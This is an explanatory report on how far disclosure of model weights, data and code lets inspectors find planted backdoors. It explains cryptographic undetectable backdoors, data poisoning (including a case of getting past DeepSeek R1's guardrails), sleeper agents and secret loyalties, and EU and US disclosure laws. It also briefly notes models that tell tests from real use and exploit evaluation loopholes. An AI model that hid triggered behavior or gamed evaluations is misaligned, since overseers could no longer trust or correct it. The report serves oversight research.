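# What disclosure of AI models can and cannot prove about hidden behavior

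## Models, backdoors and what an inspector can be shown

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behavior comes mostly from numbers set during training rather than from instructions a person wrote. Proposals for overseeing such models often require developers to disclose things such as these numbers, the training data and the training code. Someone may deliberately hide a behavior in a model, so that the model works normally until it receives a secret signal. The question here is how far disclosure would let an outsider find such a behavior or rule it out.

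### How a model gets its behavior

Most current systems are neural networks, which pass an input through layers of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Training starts from roughly random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the model's mistakes. After training, the weights are nearly the whole model, so anyone who has the file containing them and knows the network's design can run it. Some developers let the public download the file ("open-weight" models). Others keep it on their own servers and let customers send queries.

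The adjustments come from the training data. General-purpose models first go through pre-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, this stage uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Fine-tuning is later training for a particular purpose, on a smaller set of chosen examples or with rewards for the outputs the developer wants. It needs much less computing power, and a different company may do it. A model can therefore acquire behavior at more than one stage and from more than one company.

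Training code specifies how training adjusts the model. Kroll, Huey and colleagues point out in *Accountable Algorithms* (2016), a law review article on automated decisions, that the code of a machine-learning system shows the learning method but not the decision rule, which emerges from the data. Someone who read the training code of a loan model would learn how its maker fits a model to past loans, but not who gets a loan.

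Chance also affects a model's weights and answers. A random seed is the number from which a computer generates its "random" choices, which in language-model training include the starting weights and the order of the data. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 small language models at five sizes and added five existing ones, keeping the code, data and settings the same and changing only the seeds. Overall accuracy barely depended on the seed, but individual answers did. Agreement between models that differed only in their seed settled at about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The largest model had 410 million weights, tiny by current standards, so the figure may not hold for larger models. Still, an inspector has no single correct set of weights to compare a suspect model with, because two honest training runs already differ.

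Even a model's weights do not fully determine its decisions. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) kept a language model's weights fixed and changed only the arithmetic used to run it. They tested it on 204,204 records from four public tasks, including mortgage lending. A common lower-precision way of multiplying numbers flipped 41 decisions on one Nvidia chip and 39 on another. Settings typical of commercial use, which can also round the weights, had larger effects. Under one of them, a larger model selected 54% of people in an employment task, compared with 45% in the reference run. An inspector who wants to examine the rule a bank actually applies therefore needs to know how the bank runs the model.

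### The bank's loan classifier

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard illustration of a backdoor. A bank pays an outside company, called Snoogle, to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans based on a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank tests the classifier on applications it has held back and finds it accurate. But Snoogle has built in a way to get any application approved by changing it very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount, and can sell these changes to customers. The classifier might refuse a customer who requests $20,000 but approve the same customer for $20,013.47.

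The hidden mechanism is the backdoor, the altered digits are the trigger, and the secret that lets Snoogle work out the right digits is the backdoor key. Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of procedures. One trains a classifier and returns it with a key. The other takes any form and the key, and returns a nearly identical form on which the classifier gives the opposite answer. The bank's accuracy test misses the backdoor because it uses ordinary applications, which almost never contain the right digits.

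In a language model, the trigger can be a phrase or a whole situation. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI systems, imagine a coding assistant that inserts security flaws only when it sees signs that the software is American, such as local conventions for writing comments. Some planted behavior has no fixed trigger and activates in a certain kind of conversation, which users can word in endless ways. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to encourage extreme acts, but only where the user already held extreme views and acting on them would help one politician. They call this a narrow secret loyalty.

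### Telling planted behavior from other faults

A strange approval is weak evidence of tampering, because the bank will see plenty of odd decisions even from a classifier with no backdoor. Some are plain errors. Others arise because equally accurate models can give different results for the same person. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that a bank may therefore struggle to justify refusing a loan that another, equally accurate model would have approved. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes the same effect in credit scoring, where running one training program several times on different parts of the data produces several models, and so a spread of scores for one person.

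Adversarial examples are harder to tell apart from backdoors. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong, and such inputs exist even for classifiers that nobody has tampered with. Goldwasser and colleagues describe three differences. Anyone may be able to find and use a natural adversarial example, whereas using a backdoor requires the key. A malicious trainer can also add a backdoor where the honest training method would have guaranteed that no adversarial examples exist. Finally, if a form consists of *d* numbers, natural adversarial examples need a change of roughly √*d*, while the backdoor needs only about *d*^ε, where ε is a small positive number. For example, if *d* = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, the changes are 100 and about 2.5, ignoring constants. In practice, these differences are of limited help to an inspector. Someone who finds that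 changing a few digits flips a decision has found a weakness, but Snoogle can say that it is a natural adversarial example.

Training can also produce behavior that nobody wanted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations. To an inspector this can look much like a backdoor, because the model behaves well under test and differently elsewhere. A backdoor differs in that someone chose it and holds a key to it, but the weights contain no record of what anyone intended. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a deployed leading model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, behavior that does not by itself show whether anyone put it there.

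Whether a hidden behavior was planted or arose by accident still matters. Accidental faults may be hard to find, but someone who plants a behavior can hide it where they expect the inspection to miss it.

### Who might plant it

In the bank's case the culprit is the developer, but it could also be one person inside the company. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) counts malicious changes by employees or contractors with privileged access among the risks that developers should report to regulators. It notes that leading developers admit they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a state's intelligence service. A contractor that supplies training examples or does the fine-tuning also has an opportunity to plant a backdoor.

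An outsider can plant hidden behavior in a model by adding or altering training examples. This is called data poisoning, and Banerjee and Aarne regard it as the main route. They cite a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text into public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then get past the model's safety guardrails. They also cite a finding by researchers at the AI company Anthropic that 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. If the number needed stays about the same as training sets grow, the poisoned documents become a smaller share of what an inspector has to search.

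How much disclosure can achieve depends a lot on who planted the backdoor. If an outsider poisoned the developer's data, the developer is a victim with every reason to help, and its records are probably honest even where they are incomplete. If the developer planted the backdoor, the suspect has handled every file the inspector receives. An insider attack falls between these cases, because the company may be sincere even though the employee who prepares the files is not.

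### What an inspector can reach

The usual classification of access comes from Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

| Access | What the inspector gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Test sets; searches, by hand or by program, for inputs that cause failures |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output | Searches guided by that information |
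| De facto white-box | Freedom to run any analysis on the model indirectly, without copying the weights | The white-box methods, short of taking a copy away |
| White-box | The weights, the intermediate values the network computes, and the ability to fine-tune | Searches that calculate which change to an input would matter most; study of internal mechanisms; further training to bring out dormant abilities |
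| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, deployment details, the developer's own test results | Checks on the data and the method; better-aimed tests |

Outside-the-box access concerns different objects from white-box access and is not a higher level of it. An inspector could hold all of Snoogle's training data without being able to send the classifier a form. For finding hidden behavior, such records can be more useful than extra queries. Lamerton and Roger tested their disloyal models with five query-only techniques and detected nothing unless the auditor already knew which politician the model favored. A second AI model that read samples of the training data picked out poisoned examples even when they made up only about 3% of the mix, though less precisely as the share fell.

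Papers use "white-box" differently, so claims about "white-box audits" are easy to misread. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), white-box access includes the training data and the whole production pipeline, and the typical outside regulator has only black-box access. Goldwasser and colleagues use "white-box" for an inspector who receives a complete description of the model. That narrower sense is more useful for backdoors because it separates what the weights contain from where they came from. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) treat access to the model, information about it, and time as separate dimensions. They find that outside evaluators often get only query access, information they cannot verify, and days when they might want weeks. Two outside groups had less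 than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Efficient algorithms and hardness assumptions

A white-box inspector may be unable to find a backdoor in a model, even though any backdoor is somewhere in the file. Much of cryptography depends on people being unable to work out particular facts from files they possess.

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure. Computer scientists call it efficient if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as *n*³ for a problem of size *n*. With *n* = 100, that is a million steps, which a computer finishes almost instantly. A procedure that needs 2ⁿ steps would take about 10³⁰ steps for the same *n*, or some 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second, and each increase of one in *n* doubles the time.

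Some problems have no known efficient algorithm, though nobody has proved that none exists. A hardness assumption is the belief that none does. Some examples involve lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One such problem is to find the shortest distance between any two points in a lattice, given a description of it. This is easy in two dimensions, but cryptographers assume that no efficient method can find even a roughly correct answer in hundreds of dimensions. They have used that assumption to build encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

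Goldwasser and colleagues connect backdoors to problems of this kind. They show that, for certain simple models, any efficient method of spotting their backdoor would also yield an efficient method for solving a lattice problem. So if the lattice problem is hard, an inspector who can see every weight but has limited computing time cannot spot the backdoor. This conclusion is conditional, and stating it exactly requires defining "undetectable", but it is a much stronger kind of claim than a report that existing detection tools failed.

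### Publication, access and verification

A publication rule would make Snoogle post its weights on a website, where anyone could study them, including rivals and fraudsters, but nobody would have to. A rule could instead require access, meaning that Snoogle must open its weights, data and code to a named inspector. Casper and colleagues describe ways to give access without publication, including controlled interfaces, secure rooms on the developer's premises, and confidentiality duties like those of financial auditors.

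Verification means establishing that a claim is true. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) lists access and verification as separate capacities needed to govern AI. The bank's case shows why. Snoogle could publish one set of weights and run another, or give the inspector a dataset with the poisoned examples removed. Kroll and colleagues raised the same worry about automated decisions in general, since even when a rule is public, people can still doubt that it was applied in their own case. They argue that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability, and that cryptographic tools can sometimes prove that a decision followed an announced procedure while keeping parts of that procedure secret. Current disclosure laws combine these demands in different proportions.

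A rule that requires verification has to specify the claim to be verified. "These are the weights the bank runs" is a claim about a file, and the bank can check it by comparing the file with a fingerprint taken earlier. "Snoogle produced these weights from this data with this code" is a claim about the past and is considerably harder to check. "This classifier has no backdoor" is a claim about its behavior on every form anyone could submit, and an accurate account of the weights, data and code does not prove it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a trainer can run the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and still plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers.

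## What disclosure rules make developers reveal

The main disclosure laws in the European Union, California and New York require developers to publish information about their models, such as summaries of training data and plans for handling serious risks. None of these laws requires them to publish weights, training data or code. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can demand weights and source code for confidential inspections, but only since August 2026.

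Legislators wrote these rules mainly for purposes other than finding backdoors. The EU wanted companies that build on someone else's model to understand it, copyright holders to be able to enforce their rights, and regulators to keep track of the most capable models. The sponsor of AB 2013, California's law on training data, wanted consumers to "better evaluate if they have confidence" in an AI system, according to *AB 2013*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are about catastrophes, including accidents in which a developer loses control of its model. A data summary can help a novelist decide whether to complain about copyright even if it doesn't reveal anything about a hidden trigger.

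### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. In the text the European Commission gives for July 2026, Article 53 places four duties on their developers. They must keep technical documentation and provide it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They must also give a shorter set of information to companies that want to build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content.

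Annex XI of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)*, lists what the technical documentation must contain. This includes the network's architecture and number of weights, the training method, the reasons for the main design choices, the computing power used, where the data came from, and how the developer cleaned it. Developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, must also include their evaluation results and, where applicable, details of their adversarial testing. Annex XI entitles the AI Office to these descriptions of the model, but not to the weights themselves.

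The public summary contains less. According to *TechOps* (2025), a paper on documentation under the Act, the summary's template asks for an overview of the data's origin, a list of the main collections and an explanation of other sources. A developer could fill it in honestly without knowing that one of the collections contained poisoned documents.

Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed it, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. That chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies to models with systemic risk. Signatories write a safety framework and a report on each model for the AI Office. They publish summaries only where doing so helps assess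 or reduce systemic risk, and they may leave out commercial secrets and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

The chapter calls for more disclosure to outside evaluators. Where appropriate, they should get the values computed inside the network, relevant training data and a version of the model with few safeguards. It gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations, far longer than some outside groups have had. But a signatory does not need outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already judged safe, or if it searches early and finds nobody qualified.

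Under *Article 92*, the Commission may evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It set out the details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July. It can ask for access to source code, weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and for the ability to change the model's state during use. This access can extend to everything the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging, which a dishonest developer could use to see what the inspectors were looking for. The regulation's list does not mention training data, although employee-level access might include it.

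These enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, the date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Article 101 of the Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

### California and New York

AB 2013 applies to developers who have offered Californians a generative AI system (one that produces text, images or other content) released since the start of 2022, with narrow exemptions for security, aviation and federal defense. Developers must post a high-level summary of their training data on their websites, covering twelve items. These include the sources or owners of the datasets, the rough number of data points, whether the data include copyrighted or personal material, whether the developer bought or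 licensed them, and whether it cleaned or modified them. The current wording is in *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* (2025), on AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

The law does not require developers to file anything with a regulator, and it names no enforcement agency and sets no penalty. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), Shen, Liu and colleagues at Stanford University expect enforcement to come through California's general unfair competition law, under which the attorney general can seek at most $2,500 per violation.

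California's SB 53 covers "frontier" developers, whose models take more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, with basic facts such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summaries of their risk assessments. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

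Other information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The summaries and incident reports are exempt from public-records requests. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

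New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely copies SB 53. According to the New York State Senate's text, it shortens the usual deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours, requires large developers to file a statement identifying their main owners, and lets the state's new AI office consider further reporting and publication requirements. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A 2026 amendment cut both maximums by 90 percent, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

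### Open weights and open source

Some developers voluntarily publish their models' weights, which these laws let them keep secret. Many call these open-weight models "open source", but definitions of that term differ in how much else developers must release.

The AI Act exempts some open-source models from its documentation duties, but none with systemic risk. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a license that lets anyone use, modify and share the model. The developer does not have to release training code or data, but must still publish a summary of the training content. The AI Office may therefore receive no technical documentation for a smaller open model, even though its weights are public.

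The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, set a stricter standard for AI in 2024. It also requires the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent one. Developers do not have to release data they cannot legally share. Someone looking for a backdoor could still miss it, because a rebuilt model could match the original on ordinary tasks but lack its hidden behavior.

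The table compares what each arrangement makes available.

| Rule or practice | Public | Regulator or other chosen recipients | Can stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 | Summary of training content | Technical documentation on request; a shorter version for companies building on the model | Weights, training data, code |
| EU code, safety chapter (voluntary) | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where necessary | Full framework and reports; for evaluators, some internal values and relevant data | Full training data, training code, and usually the weights |
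| Commission evaluations | Nothing | Weights, source code and up to employee-level access, if requested | Anything the Commission does not request |
| AB 2013 | High-level data summary | Nothing | Weights, training data, code |
| SB 53 | Model report; for large developers, framework and risk summaries | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | Weights, training data, code |
| RAISE Act (from 2027) | As SB 53, plus a list of large developers that have filed | As SB 53, plus an ownership statement | Weights, training data, code |
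| Open-weight release | Weights and enough information to run them | Nothing further | Often training data and code |
| Open Source Initiative definition | Weights, code, detailed data information | Nothing further | Data the developer cannot share |

### Provisions on tampering

Few of these rules deal with deliberate tampering, and those that do mostly treat the developer as the victim.

Article 53 and Annex XI do not mention backdoors or sabotage. Their closest requirement is to document any measures for detecting unsuitable data sources. The EU code defines insider threats broadly enough to include hostile senior managers, and it contains four measures against such threats. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists background checks, staff training and sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running a model. The fourth measure, checking training data for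 signs of tampering, is the most direct response to planted behavior in any of the rules above. Because the developer does the checking, this measure may catch an outsider or a rogue employee but does little about a company that poisoned its own data.

AB 2013 has no provision on tampering. Read literally, its item on cleaning and modification would require a developer that added poisoned examples to mention the change and its purpose, but a developer willing to plant a backdoor is unlikely to report it honestly.

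SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized modification by insiders or outsiders. Such a modification is reportable in its own right only if it causes death or bodily injury. This wording does not clearly cover data poisoning, because the developer's own authorized training run changes the weights. If the company's leaders ordered a backdoor, the modification was authorized.

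Both laws prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A large developer that denied having planted a dangerous backdoor could therefore face a penalty, but only if someone discovered the backdoor. SB 53's protection for employees who report catastrophic dangers may be more useful for exposing a backdoor than its disclosure duties, since an engineer may know about one that is undocumented.

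None of these provisions covers Snoogle's loan classifier, because it is not a general-purpose, generative or frontier model. The EU would treat it as a high-risk system, since it judges people's creditworthiness. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties take effect, Article 15 will require measures against data poisoning where appropriate, but it is aimed at attacks by unauthorized third parties, and Snoogle is the developer. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) lists data poisoning among the risks that distinguish AI from other software.

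### Levels of data transparency

"Data transparency" can mean anything from a sentence on a website to a copy of the whole dataset. Shen and colleagues distinguish five forms and group them into documentation (level 1) and access (level 2). The examples below apply these forms to Snoogle.

| Level | What the outsider gets | What Snoogle might provide |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Information about the dataset | "Two million past loans, with names removed" |
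| 1b | Information about how the developer obtained it | The name of the credit bureau that sold the records |
| 2a | Answers on whether a particular item is in the data | "Yes, your 2019 loan is included" |
| 2b | Part of the data | A sample of 10,000 loans |
| 2c | All of the data | All two million loans |

AB 2013 and the EU's public summary reach only level 1, where outsiders can read the developer's statements but often can't use the finished model to check them.

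AB 2013 requires developers to disclose whether they bought or licensed their datasets. If two developers train on identical copies of a million news articles, and everything else about the training is the same, down to the random choices, their models will have identical weights even if only one developer paid the publishers. No test of the models can therefore show which developer paid. An outsider would need to see the contracts or receive a complaint from a publisher, and Shen and colleagues think regulators may have to depend on such complaints.

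Developers' statements about what their training data contains are somewhat easier to challenge. If a chatbot reproduces a private medical record, its developer's claim to have used no personal information looks doubtful. But a model can retain text without reproducing it on request, so a failure to extract anything proves little. Reproducing a passage is not conclusive evidence that the model was trained on it, either. Shen and colleagues cite research in which language models completed, word for word, passages that were not in the training data.

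An inspector who receives a dataset can look for evidence that the developer used it, for example by checking whether the model assigns its examples higher probabilities than similar unused ones. It is much harder to establish that the developer has handed over all the training data, including any poisoned examples, because the inspector must guess what might be missing.

### Gaps in specification, enforcement and impact

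Shen and colleagues argue that data-transparency laws rest on three fallacies, each of which makes the laws achieve less than legislators hope.

The specification gap is the gap between a law's aim and the information it requires. Disclosures under AB 2013 can show that a dataset contains personal information, but a woman who wants to know whether it contains her own needs membership access (2a), which Shen and colleagues find in no current law. Sometimes even full access to the data would not be enough. Representative data do not guarantee an unbiased model, and a developer can correct for unrepresentative data during training. Data access also cannot rule out backdoors, because a trainer can plant one without changing the data. Shen and colleagues match their main goals to the disclosures each requires, and these goals include privacy, data quality, copyright and the treatment of data workers,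 but not detecting tampering.

Their enforcement gap concerns whether anyone makes developers disclose, and disclose accurately. They compare this to American food labels, which inspired many proposals for AI. In random samples in 1994, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped random checks, and from 1998 to 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. AB 2013 gives developers even less reason to be thorough, because a full account of the training data could invite a copyright suit, which may cost far more than the penalty for a vague account.

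The comparison probably understates the difficulty for AI, because a laboratory can measure the vitamin C in a carton of juice but has no equivalent test for most AB 2013 statements. But Shen and colleagues wrote before the Commission's regulation of July 2026. An EU inspector with employee-level access could compare at least some of a developer's statements with its internal files. It is unclear whether the Commission has enough specialists to do this often. Shen and colleagues doubt that existing privacy and consumer agencies have the expertise to investigate misleading data disclosures.

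The impact gap arises when accurate information changes nothing. Consumers may not understand it, or may have no better product to switch to if every developer trains on much the same internet material. Companies can also comply in unhelpful ways, such as listing thousands of sources in no useful order or writing only "publicly available online content". Shen and colleagues therefore recommend designing disclosures for journalists, academics and non-profits who can interpret them for everyone else.

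## What undetectable means, and what testing alone can show

After a complete and honest disclosure, the inspector still has to decide whether the model contains a backdoor. Cryptographers have an exact definition of when that is hopeless, and it is based on a guessing game.

### The detection game

Someone tosses a fair coin out of the inspector's sight. On heads, the inspector receives a loan classifier from the honest training method. On tails, the classifier comes from Snoogle's backdooring method, and Snoogle keeps the key. The inspector examines the classifier with whatever access the game allows and answers "clean" or "backdoored". The measure of success is the distinguishing advantage:

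advantage = | P("backdoored", when the model is backdoored) − P("backdoored", when the model is clean) |

where P is the probability that the inspector gives that answer. If a test flags 30% of backdoored models and 10% of clean ones, its advantage is 0.2. An inspector who relies on it wins the game 60% of the time, since the chance of winning is one half plus half the advantage.

A test that flags every model catches every backdoor but has an advantage of zero, so a detection rate means little without the rate of false alarms. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) object in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that results for almost all published defenses cover only backdoored models. False alarms matter even more outside the game, where backdoored models are presumably much rarer than one in two. Suppose a test flags 90% of backdoored models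 and 5% of clean ones, an advantage of 0.85. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, fewer than one in fifty of the flagged models will have one.

The definition covers every feasible test, even tests by inspectors who have read Snoogle's backdooring code. Snoogle keeps only the key and its random choices secret.

"Clean" always means clean relative to a particular honest training method. An extra component would stand out if the bank had ordered a small network of a standard design, but it might go unnoticed if honest models of that type were large and irregular. A claim that a backdoor is undetectable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the honest method.

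### Kinds of undetectability

Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if every efficient inspector's advantage is negligible. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of *n*, the backdoor's security parameter, which is roughly the length of its key. An advantage of 1/*n*³ is not negligible, but 2⁻ⁿ is. At *n* = 100, these are one in a million and about one in 10³⁰. Because the definition concerns what happens as *n* grows, it gives no figure for a particular model.

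The main versions differ in what the inspector receives and how much computing the inspector can do.

| Kind of undetectability | What the inspector gets | Computing power | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to inputs of the inspector's choice | Feasible amounts | One-way functions exist (explained below) |
| White-box, computational | The full description, with every weight | Feasible amounts | Specific problems are hard, such as certain lattice problems |
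| White-box, statistical | The full description, with every weight | Unlimited | None, for the undetectability itself |

Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker version for inspectors who see only averages, such as the accuracy figure from the bank's own test.

Statistical undetectability depends on the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models, which is the largest advantage any test could have, however long it ran. Pichler and colleagues use this distance to give the error rate of the best possible detector, which is one half minus half the distance. At a distance of 0.02, even that detector would be wrong 49% of the time.

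A backdoor that is white-box undetectable is also black-box undetectable, because anyone who has the weights can run the model and collect its answers. The reverse does not hold, since a backdoor can be obvious in the weights without showing in the answers. If no test at all has more than a negligible advantage, then no efficient test does. But someone with unlimited time may be able to detect a computationally undetectable backdoor by trying every possible key.

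A backdoor can be statistically undetectable under a published definition and still fail the strict computational one. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) requires only that the distance tend to zero, which is less strict than being negligible. In the paper's construction, the network's first layer compresses *n* numbers into *m*, and the distance is roughly √(*m*/*n*), or about 0.01 for a million numbers compressed into 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. A quick calculation on the weights achieves an advantage of about this size, so the backdoor fails the strict computational definition. For one model the difference hardly matters, since the inspector would be right about 50.5% of the time. But if Snoogle sold thousands of models and backdoored all of them, an inspector could combine these small advantages into real evidence.

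Even if a backdoor is undetectable, an inspector with unlimited computing power could search a model of this type until they found a working key. But honestly trained models of the same type almost certainly have working keys too, although nobody can feasibly find them, so finding one would not prove that Snoogle had planted anything.

### Properties that people mistake for undetectability

Developers of new backdoors often call them undetectable because existing tools miss them. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss a 2021 paper by Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, whose hand-made backdoors were said to "not introduce artifacts" because they beat the defenses of the time. This shows only that those defenses failed, and a better tool could still detect the backdoors.

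Pichler and colleagues prove that if the range of possible training examples is infinite, every detector that does not know how the attacker works will do no better than guessing on some combination of clean data and attack. If the range is finite, such a detector needs a minimum number of training examples, which they find impractical for all but the smallest tables of data. The attack in their theorem is fitted to the detector, however, so another detector might catch it. By contrast, the lattice-based backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues defeats every efficient detector at once, if its hardness assumption holds.

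A backdoor that is hard to trigger by accident may still be easy to detect. Goldwasser and colleagues first describe a simple backdoor that activates when a checksum of the input matches a secret pattern of *n* bits. A given input matches a randomly chosen pattern with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so ordinary use will practically never trigger it. However, someone who reads the weights can see the check and learn the pattern.

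Another separate property is non-replicability, which means that seeing triggered inputs does not help anyone else make new ones. The definition compares an attacker who has only the model with one who can also request triggered versions of any inputs. The backdoor is non-replicable if the second attacker is at most negligibly better at producing a new example. The definition has to be comparative because a model may have natural adversarial examples that anyone can find.

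The white-box backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues are undetectable, but their key is easy to copy. The key is a list of numbers that the holder adds to the input, so anyone who obtained one form before and after the change could subtract the original from the changed version to recover the key, then use it on any other form. The bank could therefore learn the key from a single customer who confessed and handed over both versions.

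Resistance to removal is a separate property. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives the same answers and does not change under standard further training. A customer who retrained the network that way would therefore leave any backdoor in place. But the conversion builds error correction into the weights, which an inspector might notice.

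One example is sleeper agents, language models that researchers train to behave well until a trigger appears. Some have kept their hidden behavior through later safety training. Yet Lamerton and Roger cite work in which linear probes, simple weighted sums of a network's internal values, could detect sleeper agents. It is still unclear whether such probes would work on models trained specifically to evade them.

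### Four jobs for an inspector

In the detection game, the inspector must judge a model without a suspicious input to examine. A regulator who reviews a model before release is in this position. But an inspector might want to reconstruct the trigger, flag triggered inputs as they arrive, or make the backdoor harmless. A proof that one of these tasks is impossible does not show whether the others are possible.

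Reconstruction means recovering the rule that determines which inputs are triggers. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a defender needs reconstruction when the rule is complex, because an attacker can replace every trigger the defender blocks. Kaneko also proves that reconstruction is feasible for one large class of backdoors, in which the attacker plants the rule only through the labels on poisoned training examples.

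If the attacker trained the model to follow the rule using, say, 5,000 labeled examples, a defender with 5,000 examples of the same kind can repeat that training and obtain a working copy of the rule. The attacker therefore could not have planted, by training, a rule too hard for the defender to learn in the same way.

The examples are hard to get. They have to be representative and labeled as triggered or not, and Kaneko notes that access to the weights does not provide them. In practice they come from deliberate attempts to provoke the model or from investigating an incident, so an inspector who reviews a model before anything has gone wrong may have none. The result also does not cover attackers who tamper with the weights or the randomness of training.

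In flagging, unlike judging, the inspector has a particular input to examine. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which the defender receives a model and one input and must say whether that input is the trigger. The bank can flag inputs because it sees every application, but a regulator who receives a copy of the weights cannot, because it sees none.

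A defender may be able to neutralize a backdoor without knowing that it exists. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to hand washing, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

### A backdoor built on digital signatures

The black-box theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues relies on digital signatures, which people use to prove that a message came from them. The signer has a secret signing key and publishes a matching verification key. Anyone can check a signature with the verification key, but nobody without the signing key can feasibly produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing many other signed messages.

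In the backdoored model, a signature check runs alongside the original classifier. If part of the input is a valid signature on the rest, the model gives whatever answer the key holder has requested. Otherwise, it gives the same answer as the original classifier.

Suppose an inspector could tell the two models apart with an advantage of 0.1. If we run the same inspection on each model, with the same random choices, both models give the same answers as long as no query contains a valid signature, so the inspector asks the same questions and reaches the same verdict. The verdicts can differ only if some query contains a valid signature, so an advantage of 0.1 requires this to happen in at least 10% of runs.

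Such an inspector would give a forger a practical way to forge signatures. The forger could build the backdoored model using only the public verification key, run the inspection on it, and check whether any of the inspector's queries contains a valid signature. At least 10% of the time, one will, even though nobody used the signing key. So if forging is infeasible, the inspector's advantage must be negligible.

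The same reasoning applies even if the inspector can also query the original classifier and compare the two models directly, because finding one input on which they disagree would amount to forging a signature. Real inspectors rarely have a clean copy for comparison.

The theorem requires only the weak assumption that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Secure signature schemes can be built from any such function. The theorem also applies to every training method, because the signature check does not depend on how the original classifier works.

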